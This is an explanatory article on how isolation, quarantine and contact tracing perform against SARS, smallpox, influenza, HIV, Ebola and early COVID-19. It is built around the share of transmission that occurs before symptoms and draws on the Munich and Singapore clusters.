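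SARS was the easiest of the four diseases to control, and Fraser and colleagues concluded that effective isolation of patients would be enough without contact tracing. Their calculation assumed the best case, with no delays. They made it after SARS had been stopped, so it explains the containment in hindsight.

For smallpox, Fraser and colleagues used Eichner and Dietz's reconstruction of an outbreak in Nigeria and counted the rash as the first symptom. Nishiura and colleagues later estimated that about 24% of transmission happens before the rash, which is slightly above the range Fraser and colleagues used. If isolation is 90% effective, the ranges in the table give an R between 0.4 and 2.8, so isolation alone might or might not bring R below 1. Adding effective contact tracing would control smallpox even at the highest plausible R0.

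That conclusion contradicted two models published in 2002, including one by Kaplan, Craft and Wein that argued for mass vaccination after a bioterrorist attack. Fraser and colleagues attributed the disagreement mainly to unrealistically high values of θ in those models. Nishiura and colleagues likewise say that earlier modellers had not carefully checked their assumptions about transmission before illness. The disagreement mattered for public health because smallpox vaccine occasionally kills people.

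The influenza estimates are much weaker. The upper limit on R0 came from a 1978 outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and Fraser and colleagues could not set a lower limit for a new strain. Their infectiousness curve relied on an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory, which suggested an average of three days from infection to transmission. They estimated from studies of viral shedding that symptoms took two days to appear.

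They judged pandemic influenza very difficult to control even if quarantine and tracing were 90% effective. With isolation alone, the outcome depends heavily on R0, which they could hardly estimate. If θ is 0.4 and isolation is 90% effective, R is 0.92 for a strain with an R0 of 2, but 1.38 for one with an R0 of 3. They also made a more convincing practical objection, that a two-day incubation period would leave tracers almost no time to find anyone. Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*, also concluded that tracing would probably not work for influenza.

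For HIV, the symptoms are those of AIDS, which usually appears years after infection, and isolation means giving up behaviour that could infect others. θ is at least 80% if people are about equally infectious throughout the years before AIDS, and close to 100% if most transmission happens soon after infection. Fraser and colleagues concluded that tracing and changes in behaviour among AIDS patients would have done little to stop the early pandemic. They left out backward tracing, which they thought might matter for HIV because the incubation period is so long and variable.

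Testing can change this conclusion by finding infected people long before they fall ill. Thompson and colleagues write that programmes that test widely for HIV and treat everyone who tests positive have helped to change the course of the pandemic. Treatment makes people less likely to infect others, so it can reduce transmission without isolation.

### Simplifications in the model

The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to catch the disease from everyone else. SARS clearly did not spread this way, since so many infections happened in hospitals. Uneven mixing need not invalidate the isolation formula if the averages for R0 and θ are right, but it can badly distort the estimates of those averages. One analysis of the Nigerian smallpox outbreak assumed random mixing and no existing immunity, and found an R0 of only 1.1. Eichner and Dietz allowed for uneven mixing and partial immunity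 and found 6.9, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 10.1. Even poor isolation would contain smallpox if R0 were 1.1, but perfect isolation from the rash onwards would not be enough if it were 6.9. The analyses also differ in their treatment of immunity, so mixing can't account for the whole gap.

Superspreading causes a related problem, because θ is a share of infections, not of people. Suppose that nine people each infect one other person after falling ill, while a tenth infects 21 before having symptoms. R0 is 3 and θ is 0.7, although nine of the ten infected nobody until they were ill. If investigators miss the tenth person, they will conclude that the disease never spreads before symptoms.

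Fraser and colleagues wrote that isolating the few SARS superspreaders early would have had "a dramatic impact". The isolation formula cannot represent this because it applies the same ε to every patient. The superspreader at the Prince of Wales Hospital was already on a ward, where isolation in effect failed for the patient whose isolation mattered most. In *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* (2023), Nielsen, Sneppen and Simonsen wrote that researchers had never understood well what superspreading means for outbreak control.

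The tracing results are optimistic too, because Fraser and colleagues assumed in every scenario with tracing that tracers found all of an isolated patient's contacts immediately. *To trace or not to trace* criticises a similar assumption in an influential model of tracing through social networks, since delays, limited resources and imperfect compliance slow tracers down. In a model of COVID-19, *Successful contact tracing systems for COVID-19 rely on effective quarantine and isolation* found that tracing made very little difference once it took more than six days on average.

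*Critical Thresholds in Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions for Epidemic Control* (2025) found that the highest R0 a response could contain fell significantly as people with asymptomatic infections made up more of the cases that contact tracers missed. Missed contacts may still isolate if they fall ill, but they probably won't if they never have symptoms.

Fraser and colleagues found another error themselves. To make their equations manageable, they treated isolation and contact tracing as independent events, but tracers can only start from an identified patient. If health workers isolate 75 of 100 SARS cases, with an R0 of 3 and a θ of 0.11, those 75 infect about 25 people before isolation, while the 25 missed cases infect 75. Even perfect tracing from the isolated patients could reach only about a quarter of the new infections. Because the equations assume independence, they count some of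 the other 75 as traceable.

Fraser and colleagues compared the equations with a simulation that followed each person separately. The equations overestimated the benefit of tracing, sometimes substantially, whenever isolation was imperfect, but agreed exactly with the simulation when isolation was perfect. Fraser and colleagues used the simulation to calculate their published limits for tracing, so the error doesn't affect their conclusions about the four diseases.

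Later modellers still found the problem difficult. Scarabel and colleagues solved it for one kind of tracing by calculating each person's chance of being traced from the chance that their infector had been detected. *Modelling preventive measures and their effect on generation times in emerging epidemics*, published a year later, still treated individuals as independent and called this an approximation.

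### Measuring θ during an outbreak

Fraser and colleagues hoped health workers would use the rule early in an outbreak, while they could still choose between measures. They proposed estimating R0 and θ from contact tracing among the first few hundred cases. To estimate θ, tracers would count how many people caught the disease from someone who had no symptoms at the time.

Thompson and colleagues point out that θ can rise during an outbreak because people with symptoms isolate and infect fewer others. In the SARS example, each case infects 0.33 people before symptoms. When isolation is 90% effective, each case infects 0.60 people in total, so tracers would find that 55% of transmission came from people without symptoms. Using 55% instead of 11% in the formula would suggest that isolation could not contain SARS, when it was already doing so. The formula should use the value of θ that would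 apply without isolation, obtained either by measuring θ very early or by correcting for the infections that isolation has prevented.

Contact tracing can also make θ look too low, because tracers usually begin with people who have fallen ill and easily miss infections that pass between people who feel well.

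## Testing the rule on quarantine, influenza and Ebola, 2005 to 2019

The 2004 rule predicts whether isolation and contact tracing can stop an outbreak, but not whether quarantine is worth imposing when isolation already works. That question was still open after SARS, when several countries had quarantined large numbers of people, only a tiny percentage of whom turned out to be infected.

### When quarantine adds to isolation

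In *When Is Quarantine a Useful Control Strategy for Emerging Infectious Diseases?* (2006), Day, Park and colleagues calculated how many infections quarantine prevents when health workers are already isolating the sick. If the reproduction number under isolation alone, R_I, is below one, each initial case leads to a total of 1/(1 − R_I) cases, including itself, before the outbreak dies out.

Now suppose that an infected person enters quarantine before falling ill with probability q, and that quarantine prevents a share p of the infections that person would otherwise cause. R falls to (1 − qp)R_I, and the number of infections averted per initial case is

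1/(1 − R_I) − 1/(1 − (1 − qp)R_I)

The formula gives these totals:

| R with isolation alone | Total cases per initial case, no quarantine | Quarantine half effective (qp = 0.5) | Perfect quarantine (qp = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.9 | 1 |

Quarantine averts most of an outbreak when isolation barely works, even if the quarantine is mediocre. When isolation works well, it prevents most infections by itself, so even perfect quarantine averts only one more per initial case. If R_I, the average number of people each case infects under isolation alone, is above one, containing the outbreak requires quarantine or some other measure.

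Day and colleagues estimated an R_I of 0.28 to 0.46 for SARS and concluded that mass quarantine had been a poor use of resources compared with faster and more secure isolation. With an R_I of 0.5 and a p of 0.05, perfect quarantine would avert about one infection for every ten initial cases. But their conclusion depends on isolation having worked that well. Given Hong Kong's delays, R under isolation alone could have been close to one, in which case quarantine would have made a large difference.

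Quarantine helps much only if two further conditions hold. It must prevent a large share of the infections each infected person would cause, which usually means that people spread the disease before they have symptoms. Tracers must also be able to find infected people in time, which they can't do if the period without symptoms is very short. If that period is very long, as with hepatitis B, infected people have too many contacts to trace, and quarantine would have to last too long.

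Day and colleagues listed smallpox among the diseases best suited to quarantine and estimated that nearly all of its transmission came from people without symptoms. Fraser and colleagues had put the figure at no more than 20%. Day and colleagues based their estimate on the typical lengths of the incubation, latent and infectious periods rather than on records of who infected whom, and the later reconstruction by Nishiura and colleagues also contradicts it. An error of that size would reverse the advice on isolation, so the formula's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the estimates that go into it.

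### Quarantine or daily checks

Quarantine also speeds up isolation, because someone is watching when a quarantined person falls ill. Day and colleagues pointed out that health officials could get most of this benefit by telling contacts to report to a hospital at the first symptom.

The choice between quarantine and active symptom monitoring became a public dispute during the West African Ebola epidemic. American officials put a nurse returning from the region in a quarantine tent in New Jersey, then let her go home to Maine and monitored her for symptoms there. Corey Peak told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2017) that this episode had prompted his group to compare the two policies. *Comparing nonpharmaceutical interventions for containing emerging epidemics* (Peak, Childs and colleagues, 2017) simulated seven diseases under each policy. In active symptom monitoring, health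 workers check contacts once or twice a day and isolate anyone who falls ill.

They took R0 and the incubation period from earlier studies. The timing of infectiousness is harder to observe, so they searched for timings that would reproduce the known gaps between the start of one patient's symptoms and the start of the next patient's. The table gives their middle estimates.

| Disease | R0 | Start of infectiousness | Longest infectious period |
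|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | 1.83 | 0.3 days after symptoms | 12 days |
| SARS | 2.9 | 0.2 days after symptoms | 22 days |
| Smallpox | 4.75 | with symptoms | 17 days |
| Influenza A | 1.54 | 0.2 days before symptoms | 3 days |
| MERS | 0.95 | 1.6 days before symptoms | 16 days |
| Pertussis (whooping cough) | 4.75 | 2.1 days before symptoms | 69 days |
| Hepatitis A | 2.25 | 5.3 days before symptoms | 13 days |

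In a well-resourced setting, tracers found 90% of contacts, usually within a day, and isolation was 90% effective. Under these conditions, either policy controlled Ebola and MERS, though the R0 of MERS, another coronavirus disease, is already about one. Only quarantine controlled hepatitis A, and neither policy controlled pertussis.

Quarantine reduces transmission more than monitoring does because it prevents the infections that monitored people cause between becoming infectious and being isolated. This advantage is greatest when the infectious period is short. Compared with monitoring, quarantine cut R by more than 65% for influenza and hepatitis A. It cut R by less than 10% for pertussis, because the few days before isolation are a small part of an infectious period that can last two months. The extra benefit was small for Ebola and SARS. Superspreading made almost no difference to the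 comparison.

Quarantine's advantage over monitoring also depended on the health system. It was larger when tracers found more contacts and reached them sooner, and smaller when monitoring led to prompt isolation. Quarantine therefore adds least where tracing is poor, although daily checks are also hardest to carry out there.

### How much delay tracing can tolerate

Peak's well-resourced tracers reached contacts quickly, but Klinkenberg and colleagues had studied slower tracing in 2006. For each disease, they calculated the smallest proportion of contacts that tracers must find to bring R below one, assuming that nobody spreads the disease once detected. They included an average delay of 3.7 days between symptoms and detection, as in the SARS outbreak.

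If each case infects 1.5 people before detection and traced contacts always enter quarantine before they become infectious, finding a third of contacts is enough to stop the outbreak from growing. Smallpox comes close to this ideal because its latent period is long. Tracing can take more than a week with little loss of effectiveness, but beyond about eleven days it quickly becomes useless because contacts are already infectious when they enter quarantine.

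For SARS, finding fewer than a third of contacts could be enough to contain an outbreak. The time from infection to detection varies a lot between SARS patients, and in the model those who go undetected longest infect the most people. Some of the people they infect fall ill early, and tracers can work backwards from them to the source.

Influenza left almost no room for delay. Tracing barely worked when it was instantaneous, and failed with a delay of about half a day.

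Klinkenberg and colleagues also modelled repeated tracing down the chain of contacts, which requires a test that detects infection in people who feel well. This helped most when ordinary tracing was close to working. For smallpox and SARS it gave tracers an extra day or two, while for influenza the improvement was probably too small to control the disease. When staff are short, repeated tracing can do harm if they pursue contacts of contacts before reaching the original patient's own contacts.

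### Influenza in 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza soon tested the pessimism about influenza. *Early Outbreak of 2009 Influenza A (H1N1) in Mexico* estimates that the first case occurred on 15 February and says the Mexican government first reported to the Pan American Health Organization on 12 April. On 27 April, WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, judged containment "not feasible" because the virus was already widespread, according to *Statement by WHO Director-General, Dr Margaret Chan* (2009). WHO recommended measures to limit the harm instead. By 11 June, 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases, and investigators in several of them could no longer trace clear chains of transmission, according to Chan's *Statement to the press* (2009).

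The first alarm came after 56 days, compared with 87 for SARS, but influenza spreads much faster. Household studies from 2009 found 2.4 to 2.9 days between one person's symptoms and the next person's, according to *Animal Models for Influenza Virus Pathogenesis and Transmission*. That makes 56 days about 19 to 23 generations, compared with about ten for SARS before its first alarm. Fraser's 2009 paper, *Pandemic potential of a strain of influenza A (H1N1)*, estimated that the virus had passed through 14 to 73 generations in Mexico by late April.

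The 2004 rule does not by itself predict this failure. The new strain was not very contagious, with a median estimate of R of 1.46 in *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*. At that R, perfect isolation could have contained it with a θ of up to 0.68. Fraser and colleagues had put θ for influenza at 0.3 to 0.5. On those figures, isolating 45% to 63% of people with symptoms as soon as they fell ill would have been enough.

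Health workers had little chance of doing that. Pham, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Pandemic H1N1 virus transmission and shedding dynamics in index case households*, followed 20 Vietnamese households in which someone had caught the new strain, examining and swabbing everyone daily. Eleven of the 59 contacts became infected. Five of them had no symptoms, and only three had a temperature above 38 °C with typical flu symptoms. The fever checks that had worked well for SARS would have missed the other eight.

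Three of the six contacts who fell ill were shedding virus the day before. This doesn't prove that they infected anyone then, and *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* reports that adults generally shed much less virus before illness than during it. θ might therefore be lower than 0.3 among people who develop symptoms.

A lower θ would not have helped much, because influenza patients infect others so soon after falling ill. With Peak and colleagues' middle estimates for the timing of infectiousness, only about 4% of transmission happens before symptoms, excluding transmission from people who never develop them. But if every patient were isolated exactly one day after symptoms began, about 70% of transmission would already have happened, and with an R0 of 1.46, R would be about one. With the longer SARS delays that Klinkenberg and colleagues assumed,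 the average influenza patient would be detected about five days after infection, just as infectiousness ended.

The 2009 pandemic fits the prediction that influenza is very hard to contain, but only weakly tests it. WHO ruled out containment because the alarm had come too late, so no one found out whether isolation and tracing would have worked against a small outbreak.

### Why early case counts cannot predict an epidemic

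Responders could act early more easily if they knew which small outbreaks would become large. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2016), in *Detecting Presymptomatic Infection Is Necessary to Forecast Major Epidemics*, showed that responders cannot reliably predict this by counting sick people, however good the counts are.

A standard approximation gives the probability of a major outbreak as

1 − (1/R0)^I

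where I is the number of people currently infected, including those still incubating the disease. Suppose that R0 is 1.34, the value they used for Ebola, and that three people are ill. If nobody else is infected, the probability of a major outbreak is 58%. If three more people are incubating the virus, it is 83%. The two outbreaks look the same to a doctor counting patients.

Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe simulated Ebola outbreaks in a population of 1,000 and stopped each one at the fourth death. They calculated the probability of a major outbreak twice, first knowing exactly who was infected and then knowing only when people had fallen ill or died. When the second calculation gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, the true probability, from the first, ranged from 0.23 to 0.83. It was either 0.23 or 0.83 in 13% of these outbreaks.

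These forecasts assumed perfect records and an exactly known R0, so they were better than any a health department could make. Testing people without symptoms improved the forecasts, but random testing had to cover most of the population. Using contact tracing to choose whom to test would require far fewer tests.

In the main version of the model, people became infectious only when symptoms began, so θ was zero. Hidden infections still made the forecast inaccurate, because people incubating the virus would later infect others. Forecasts were even worse when people could spread the disease before symptoms. A low θ makes an outbreak easier to stop, but it doesn't make it easier to tell how large the outbreak already is.

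### Ebola in West Africa, 2013 to 2016

The Ebola epidemic that began in Guinea in December 2013 infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Earlier outbreaks had ended with far fewer cases. The epidemic grew this large even though Ebola seemed well suited to isolation. Patients become severely ill, and Peak's estimates suggest they are not infectious until some hours after symptoms begin, though researchers still debate the exact timing.

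Isolation delays can explain this, because θ includes any spread between first symptoms and isolation. The table applies the rule to Peak and colleagues' middle estimates for Ebola, assuming every patient goes into perfect isolation after the same delay.

| Days from first symptoms to isolation | θ including the delay | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
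| 5 | 0.86 | 1.6 |

With an R0 of 1.83, θ has to stay below 0.55, which leaves a little over two days to isolate each patient. The exact limit is uncertain because it assumes that infectiousness peaks early in the illness, which Peak's group inferred rather than measured. A later peak would allow more time. But on any plausible infectiousness curve, delaying isolation by several days loses much of the advantage that Ebola's biology gives responders, and many West African patients stayed at home for days after falling ill.

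Burials also spread Ebola, because the body of someone who has died of it is still infectious and mourners often washed and touched it. Peak's curve ends at death, so the table leaves these infections out. If a patient died at home without anyone recognising the disease, all the infections they caused, including those at the funeral, happened before detection, so θ for that patient was effectively one.

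Isolation also requires enough beds. In their 2026 review, Thompson and colleagues give Ebola cases outnumbering secure isolation rooms as an example of how an outbreak can escape control. Suppose a district has 100 isolation beds and isolates patients two days after their symptoms begin. With 100 patients, R is 0.9 and the outbreak shrinks. With 200 patients and the same virus and staff, half go home and infect others at the full rate, so R is about 1.4 and the outbreak grows, which makes the shortage worse.

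The West African epidemic began in rural Guinea, and Thompson and colleagues note that rural patients may wait longer for a diagnosis because healthcare is harder to reach. Laboratory delays can also delay isolation. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe cite an analysis which found that combining rapid tests with slower, more accurate ones could have significantly reduced cases in Sierra Leone.

The same virus reached Nigeria, Mali, Senegal, Spain, the United States, Britain and Italy without causing a large outbreak in any of them. Chance could explain some of these outcomes. By the formula above, a single uncontrolled case with an R0 of 1.83 has a 55% chance of not starting a major outbreak, and superspreading would raise that figure. But without superspreading, the chance that none of seven such cases would start a major outbreak is less than 2%, so prompt isolation and tracing probably explain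 much of the result.

WHO declared the West African epidemic over on 14 January 2016, though another death confirmed the next day showed that small flare-ups were still possible. Ebola proved containable, as its low biological θ implied, but only after responders had spent two years shortening the delays.

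## Treating COVID-19 as a second SARS, December 2019 to March 2020

The first known COVID-19 patient fell ill on 8 December 2019 in Wuhan, a city of over 11 million people in central China. Local health officials announced an outbreak 23 days later, on 31 December, whereas SARS had spread for 87 days before its first international alarm. Zhao, Feng and colleagues compare the two responses in *Outbreak of COVID-19 and SARS in mainland China* and find that China responded faster to COVID-19 at almost every step. Wuhan had test kits by 11 January, 34 days after the first known case, compared with 166 days for SARS.

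The advantage is smaller when counted in generations of infection, because COVID-19 passed from person to person faster. *Untersuchung von SARS-CoV-2-Ausbrüchen in Deutschland* (Alpers, Haller and colleagues, 2021), a review of field investigations by Germany's public health institute, gives a mean generation time of 4.8 days for an outbreak in a Bavarian county. At that pace, the first alarm came about five generations after the first known patient, compared with ten for SARS. Others may have been infected earlier, but even if the virus had been spreading since mid-November, the alarm would have come after about nine generations.

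However, case finding was slower than for SARS, with a median time from first symptoms to diagnosis of eight days in mainland China, compared with five for SARS. Zhao and colleagues estimate that R fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 after ordinary case finding and contact tracing began in January, then rose again as the virus spread beyond Wuhan. In Guangdong in 2003, similar measures had brought R below one within a week. Both estimates are rough because doctors were still missing many cases, but they suggest that the methods that had worked against SARS were already inadequate against COVID-19.

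### Looking for fever and pneumonia

China's first case definition for COVID-19 focused on pneumonia. NEJM Journal Watch noted that the first patient diagnosed in the United States, a 35-year-old man who had visited Wuhan, developed pneumonia only on the ninth day of his illness. A doctor relying on pneumonia to recognise the disease would have had to wait more than a week, during which the patient could have infected others.

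The narrow definition also made the disease look more like SARS than it was. Early reports put the death rate at about 10% of cases, close to that of SARS. By 18 February the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention had data on 44,672 confirmed cases. It classed 81% of them as mild or less severe and put the death rate at 2.3%. The journalist Gunia (2020) had already explained on 28 January, in *Some Patients With Wuhan Coronavirus Only Show Mild Symptoms*, that mild symptoms could help the virus spread.

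Airports checked travellers for fever, as they had in 2003. But someone who boards a plane two days into a five-day incubation period has no fever when they leave or land. Modelling studies reviewed in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* estimated that screening on departure and arrival would detect only 34% to 54% of infected travellers. Another study in the review estimated that screening combined with advice to travellers could still delay a local outbreak by at least 83 days if fewer than one infected person arrived each week.

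Tests could have found infected people whom thermometers missed, but testing rules usually required symptoms too. In January and most of February, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised testing people who had a fever or respiratory symptoms and had been in the affected part of China or near a known case, so exposed people who felt well didn't qualify.

When health workers tested people regardless of symptoms, they found infections that the rules would have missed. Germany flew 126 people from Hubei, Wuhan's province, to Frankfurt on 1 February. Two were infected and neither had symptoms, according to *Transmission and clinical characteristics of asymptomatic patients with SARS-CoV-2 infection*. On the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan, 410 of the 696 people known to be infected by 5 March had no symptoms. Some of them were probably still incubating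 the virus, but testing based on symptoms would have missed them until they fell ill.

### The visitor from Shanghai

China's health minister warned on 26 January that the virus might spread during the incubation period, according to Science Chronicle's *NEJM study claiming novel coronavirus can be transmitted during incubation period flawed* (2020). The first detailed evidence from outside Asia came four days later, from a car parts company near Munich.

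A woman who worked for the company in Shanghai had visited Germany from 19 to 22 January. A 33-year-old German businessman met her on 20 and 21 January and fell ill on the 24th, with a sore throat, chills and aches. He had a fever of 39.1 °C the next day, felt better on the evening of the 26th and was back at work on the 27th. That day, his Shanghai colleague told the company that she had tested positive. By 28 January, tests had found the virus in the businessman and three more employees.

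Rothe, Schunk and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Transmission of 2019-nCoV Infection from an Asymptomatic Contact in Germany* that the visitor had been well throughout her stay and had become ill only on the flight home. They concluded that she had apparently passed on the virus while incubating it, and that experts might therefore need to reassess how the outbreak was spreading.

They had not spoken to her. One of them, Michael Hoelscher, told *Science* that they had relied on what her German colleagues remembered. Researchers from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, and the Bavarian health authority telephoned her and learned that she might have had mild symptoms in Germany. *Transmission of 2019-nCoV infection from an asymptomatic contact in Germany* (Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness, 2020) summarises the timeline that Rothe and colleagues then added to their letter,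 from an interview on 5 February. Around midnight on 20 January she had woken feeling warm, though not feverish, and taken a medicine containing paracetamol, which lowers fever. The next afternoon she was tired, which she put down to jet lag, and had slight pain in some muscles and in the bones of her chest. She first felt sick on 23 January, after landing in Shanghai.

The correction strengthened existing doubts. Rabin (2020), in *Even without symptoms, Wuhan coronavirus may spread, experts fear*, reported that week on the positions of several health bodies. Maria Van Kerkhove of WHO said the organization knew of reports of people spreading the virus before they had symptoms. She added that with other diseases, many supposedly asymptomatic people had turned out to have symptoms, and that WHO needed more detailed studies. Anthony Fauci, who directed the US National Institute of Allergy and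 Infectious Diseases, thought the German letter might be flawed but the idea was right, because trusted colleagues in China had told him of such cases. He still considered asymptomatic transmission unlikely to be driving the epidemic in China.

Scientists knew that apparently healthy people could spread disease. MPR News' *Silent spread of virus keeps scientists grasping for clues* (2020) recalls Mary Mallon, the New York cook who spread typhoid in the early twentieth century while seeming well. But scientists did not yet know whether the new coronavirus behaved like the SARS virus. Fauci told Harris (2020), a reporter for the US broadcaster NPR, that the disease was starting to resemble a severe form of influenza more than SARS.

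The dispute over the visitor's symptoms mattered less for outbreak control than it seemed to. Marc Lipsitch, who had led one of the 2003 analyses of SARS, told Rabin that having such vague symptoms was "almost the same as if she had no symptoms at all". No one would isolate a traveller for symptoms that could be jet lag, so anyone she infected during her visit counts towards θ whether or not she had muscle aches at the time.

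The letter also contained evidence that didn't depend on her memory. Two of the infected employees had met only the businessman. Harris attributed the spread among the businessman's colleagues to his quick return to work after a brief fever. But he returned on 27 January and the two tested positive a day later, which is very soon for a new infection to be detectable. He more likely infected them on or before Friday 24 January, the day his symptoms began.

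### How Bavaria stopped the cluster

Contact tracing began on the day the company heard from Shanghai, and by 28 January the company had announced that it was closing the site. Hospitals admitted everyone who tested positive, including those who were barely ill. By 11 February the cluster had reached 16 cases, and all but one of the patients developed symptoms, according to a Reuters account in Egypt Independent.

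Investigators checked calendars to see who had met whom, and compared the genetic code of the virus from different patients where those records were not enough. The World Economic Forum's *It was the saltshaker* (2020) also describes one of their findings. An infected employee was sitting back to back with a colleague in the canteen, and the investigators concluded that the virus passed between them when the colleague turned round to borrow the salt.

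Merle Böhmer and colleagues published the full reconstruction in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in May 2020. They judged that one of the 16 infections probably happened before the source had symptoms, that five more possibly did, and that another four probably happened on the day the source's symptoms began. According to Science Media Center's *Evidenz zur Verbreitung von SARS-CoV-2 aus Clusterstudien*, the cases formed four generations and investigators followed 241 contacts. Isolation, tracing and quarantine then stopped the chain of transmission.

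The cluster shows that presymptomatic spread doesn't rule out containment. Tracers already knew where to look from a positive test in Shanghai, so contacts could go into quarantine while they still felt well. Separating people who lived together also mattered. Three of the four people who stayed in a household with an isolated patient caught the virus, compared with two of 20 whose contact with the patient ended when isolation began.

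The outbreak was also unusually easy to investigate, because it began with one known visitor to a company that could reconstruct its employees' meetings. If she had not been tested after returning to China, the first sign in Germany might have been a few colleagues with what looked like winter colds.

Alpers and colleagues write that the cluster's short incubation periods and transmission before symptoms showed how the virus differed from SARS. German guidance took this into account from the first cases onwards, with tracers instructed to look for contacts from the second day before a patient's symptoms began.

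### Viral loads in Zhuhai and clusters in Singapore

In February, measurements of viral load suggested why people were passing on the virus so early. Zou and colleagues took repeated nose and throat samples from 18 patients in Zhuhai, Guangdong. Viral loads were highest soon after symptoms began, whereas in SARS they had peaked around the tenth day of illness. *Understanding Surgical Risk During COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that the one patient who never had symptoms had a viral load similar to those of the other 17.

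One case is very little evidence about asymptomatic infection, and the test detects viral genetic material without showing whether the virus can still infect anyone. The timing was harder to dismiss, because a viral load that is already high when symptoms begin has presumably been rising for some time. Even without presymptomatic spread, infectiousness early in the illness would have made hospital admission much less useful for containing the disease than it was in 2003.

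Singapore's tracers looked for presymptomatic transmission directly. *Presymptomatic Transmission of SARS-CoV-2* describes seven clusters in which it probably happened. In one, two tourists from Wuhan visited a church on 19 January and fell ill three and five days later. Three other people who attended the church that day later developed COVID-19. One had not sat near the tourists, but security camera footage showed her in a seat they had used earlier in the day.

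Across the seven clusters, investigators attributed ten infections, 6.4% of the 157 cases caught in Singapore by 16 March, to people who did not yet have symptoms. This share is closer to a minimum for θ than an estimate of it. Tracers can recognise presymptomatic transmission with confidence only when the two people met before the source fell ill and not afterwards, as at the church. As with SARS, they usually can't date infections within a household. Many later estimates of θ were several times higher.

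### Could isolation and tracing still work?

By late February, modellers had enough information to test the SARS approach against the new virus. In *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020) simulated outbreaks that began with 5, 20 or 40 imported cases. They tried R0 values of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and set the share of transmission before symptoms at less than 1%, at 15% or at 30%. They also varied the share of contacts traced and the delay between symptoms and isolation. They counted an outbreak as controlled if transmission ended within 12 weeks and before the outbreak reached 5,000 cases.

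In the model, patients infected no one else once they were isolated. Patients whom tracers had missed went into isolation some days after falling ill, while traced contacts went in as soon as they had symptoms. Tracing therefore worked mainly by removing this delay. The model did not quarantine contacts while they felt well, so it represents what Peak and colleagues had called active symptom monitoring.

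With an R0 of 1.5, most scenarios were controllable even if tracers found fewer than half of contacts, and the delay before isolation made the most difference. To control most outbreaks, tracers had to find more than 70% of contacts if R0 was 2.5 and more than 90% if it was 3.5.

More imported cases also made control less likely. Each one starts a separate chain of infections, and responders have to end every chain. If responders had a 95% chance of ending any one chain, they would end all of them 77% of the time with five imported cases, but only 13% of the time with 40. In the simulations with 40 cases and an R0 of 2.5 or more, tracing and isolation looked feasible only if less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms. *Early Insights* repeats this result without mentioning the 40 cases, which makes containment sound less achievable than Hellewell and colleagues found it to be.

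They concluded, optimistically, that highly effective tracing and isolation would control a new outbreak within three months in most scenarios. That result depended on the range of scenarios, in which the highest presymptomatic share was 30%. Many later estimates were higher. However, the simulations may have underestimated what a good tracing system could do, because real tracers could quarantine contacts before they developed symptoms, as happened in Bavaria.

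The number of imported cases was probably the more immediate problem. On 28 February, the day the study appeared, 46 countries outside China were reporting over 3,600 cases, including at least 700 on cruise ships. Excluding the ships, that is an average of about 60 per country, though a few countries had most of the cases, and undiagnosed infections are not counted. Two weeks later, He (2020), in *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks*, still considered it unclear whether isolation and tracing would be enough.

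### The case for trying SARS measures anyway

In early March, Wilder-Smith, Chiew and Lee (2020), who had experience of SARS and of Singapore's health system, asked whether the methods of 2003 could work again. In *Can we contain the COVID-19 outbreak with the same measures*, they gave five reasons why COVID-19 had already infected far more people than SARS.

The reason that has held up best is the timing of infectiousness. SARS patients shed most virus once they were visibly ill, whereas people with COVID-19 seemed to infect others early in their illness, so isolating patients when they were sick enough to go to hospital would be too late. Wilder-Smith and colleagues wrote, as Fraser and colleagues had in 2004, that the success of isolation and tracing depends on the proportion of transmission that occurs before symptoms. Their evidence included the disputed letter from Munich, but the fuller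 investigation of that cluster supported them.

They also correctly predicted that doctors would miss many patients with mild symptoms, who might then spread the virus much as people with influenza do. They warned that a disease with a lower death rate can still kill more people in total if it infects many more, as COVID-19 went on to do on an enormous scale.

Wilder-Smith and colleagues' claim that COVID-19 was more contagious than SARS was weaker. They cited a review of early estimates with a mean R0 of 3.28 and a median of 2.79, but both figures fall within the range of 2.2 to 3.6 that they gave for SARS. They also pointed to how fast cases had grown, but a shorter generation time can explain much of that growth without a higher R0. If R0 is 3, one case leads to 243 new cases after six weeks with the generation time of SARS, and to about 15,000 with a generation time of 4.8 days. They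 could not easily have seen this, because they used an early estimate of 7.5 days for the interval between successive cases, nearly as long as for SARS.

Another of their explanations was Wuhan itself, a crowded transport hub where hospitals ran out of beds. Over five million people left just before the lockdown on 23 January, many of them for the Spring Festival. These circumstances helped the outbreak grow in China and spread abroad, but they don't show that the virus couldn't be contained elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues found that the virus reached every province of mainland China within 44 days, yet strict measures probably prevented a second epicentre like Beijing during SARS.

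Finally, Wilder-Smith and colleagues noted that COVID-19 was spreading widely in the community, while SARS had spread mainly in hospitals. Chinese data support this, since health workers made up 4.1% of COVID-19 cases and 19.2% of SARS cases. But community spread was partly a result of the first two differences, because people who feel well or have a slight cough go to work instead of to hospital and infect others at work. The three researchers pointed out that once this happens often enough, contact tracers face more unknown contacts than known ones. China had traced 113,579 close contacts by 30 January and still had to restrict the movement of more than 60 million people.

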